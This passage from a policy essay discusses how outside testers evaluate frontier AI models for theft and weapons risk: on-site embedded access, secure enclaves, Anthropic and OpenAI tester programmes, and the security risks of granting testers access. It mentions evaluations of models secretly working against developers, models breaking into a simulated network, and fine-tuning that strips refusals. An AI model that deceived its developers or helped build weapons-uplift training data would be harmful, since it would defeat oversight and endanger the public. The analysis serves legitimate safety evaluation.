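Testers can also join the company temporarily. The developer vets them and gives each one a laptop and an account. The testers read internal documents, talk to engineers and choose which versions of the model to examine. If the agreement allows it, they can train a copy of the model with the developer's software. The developer usually checks their report for confidential material before they publish it.

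Testers working inside the company could check things that no remote interface would show, such as whether an earlier training run produced a higher score that the developer left out, or whether the security around the weights matches the public description. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that working on site allows deeper access under stronger security controls.

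Inside information can matter a lot in an external review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A weapons test of a fine-tuned model would benefit from the same kind of scrutiny, because it also depends on decisions that a published score doesn't reveal.

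Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for testers to work on site. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders who see only the finished model miss risks that arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. This matters for theft because a thief could take an unfinished version, and a developer may have a strong model for months before outsiders see it.

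The main drawback is that the tester is less independent. The developer decides who may enter, what they can see and which details they have to remove. Testers who want to be invited back may be reluctant to push hard. The work also takes a lot of staff time on both sides. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation.

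External testers who work on site and can read every document still depend on the developer for the fine-tuned model's score if they can't start training runs themselves.

### The tester uses a protected computing environment

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the machine. The developer loads the weights, the tester loads the questions and training data, and both approve the program that will run. The enclave trains and tests the model, releases only the results both parties agreed on, and produces a proof of which program it ran.

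In principle, this would let the tester confirm that the approved program ran on a particular set of weights. The developer could publish a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file, and the tester could compare it with the one from the enclave. The developer wouldn't see the test questions, and the tester wouldn't see the weights. The tester would still need expertise in the subject to judge the training data, because neither the proof nor the fingerprint measures its quality.

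For now, enclaves look more practical for querying a model than for training it. Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. They also note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Training a frontier model requires many chips working together, and these are much harder to seal off than a single machine. The enclave should also be on the developer's premises, out of physical reach of anyone who might try to read its memory.

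For a theft test in 2026, the best practical choice is probably to combine two of these arrangements. The developer would spend the attacker's full budget and let an outsider test the resulting model. The outsider would also get a smaller budget for unfiltered training on the developer's servers. This uses the developer's knowledge of its own model and gives the outsider a chance to beat the developer's score.

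### What testers receive now

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

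None of those terms mentions fine-tuning. If METR has the same tools as Anthropic's own teams, it can perhaps request a training run, but it is not publicly known whether it has the right to one. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Of the three, SecureBio would probably benefit most from training rights in a weapons test, because it specialises in biology, where training raised gpt-oss's scores most.

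In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table gives details of Apollo Research and Transluce's work from their *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages from OpenAI's announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

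| Tester | What it will study | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results, and tools and computing power for independent tests |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside | Problems that arise during training | Models' internal signals, which it will analyse on its own software |
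| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Copies saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests |

These descriptions don't mention a right to fine-tune either. Apollo's tools and computing power and METR's freedom to run its own elicitation experiments could allow some training, but the details aren't public. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which is a separate subject from how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

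NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of testers but thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

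Transluce's terms let it ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The same arrangement would be very useful for fine-tuned tests. A tester could ask to train a closed model for a dangerous task, and if the developer refused, readers would learn from the report that nobody outside the company had checked the claim about theft.

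Other outside tests in 2026 mostly gave testers prompt access and information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR sent each company a private report, then wrote a public one after the companies had approved which private details it could include.

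In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. Testers don't need training rights to run a model without safeguards, so the results don't show whether AISI had those rights. Fine-tuning would also add little on this network, because the score can't go any higher. AISI would need a harder network to measure what a thief could gain from fine-tuning.

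### Whether tester access creates another way in

One objection to giving external testers deep access is that attackers could bribe, deceive or hack them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and other risks. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and in extreme cases an attacker with white-box access might reconstruct its weights. Testers who work for several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

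Attackers target external testers. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its API keys in March and ran up a large bill. In May, intruders searched its public systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The stolen key worked only for models that were already public, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It still treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

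The objection is strongest against giving testers a copy of the weights. LLaMA leaked after Meta gave outsiders copies, and a testing organisation with a few dozen staff can't be expected to guard a frontier model as well as its developer does. But testers can evaluate a fine-tuned model without a copy of the weights if the developer does the training or hosts it for them. Someone who stole a tester's login could then use the model only until the developer closed the account.

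Hosted training creates a new target, the trained copy, which would be more useful than the ordinary model for making a weapon and would have no refusals or filters. The developer could limit access to a few named people on approved devices, record everything they ask, set their accounts to expire and delete the copy afterwards. It could also withhold word probabilities if the tester doesn't need them. Charnock and colleagues recommend several controls of this kind and note that other industries already use them for outside auditors.

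The added risk looks small compared with the risk from access that developers already give. Thousands of customers' staff and contractors have used Anthropic's models without filters. Half a dozen vetted testers would have a more dangerous model, but they would be much easier to monitor.

The training data may be harder to protect than the model. A good set of examples for teaching a model to fix failed virology experiments would also work, to some extent, on open-weight models, which anyone can download, even if the closed model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer and the tester should store the data as carefully as the trained copy and leave it out of the published report. Where possible, testers can train on harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as finding errors in protocols for growing yeast, though this may produce a smaller gain than a thief could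 get with better data.
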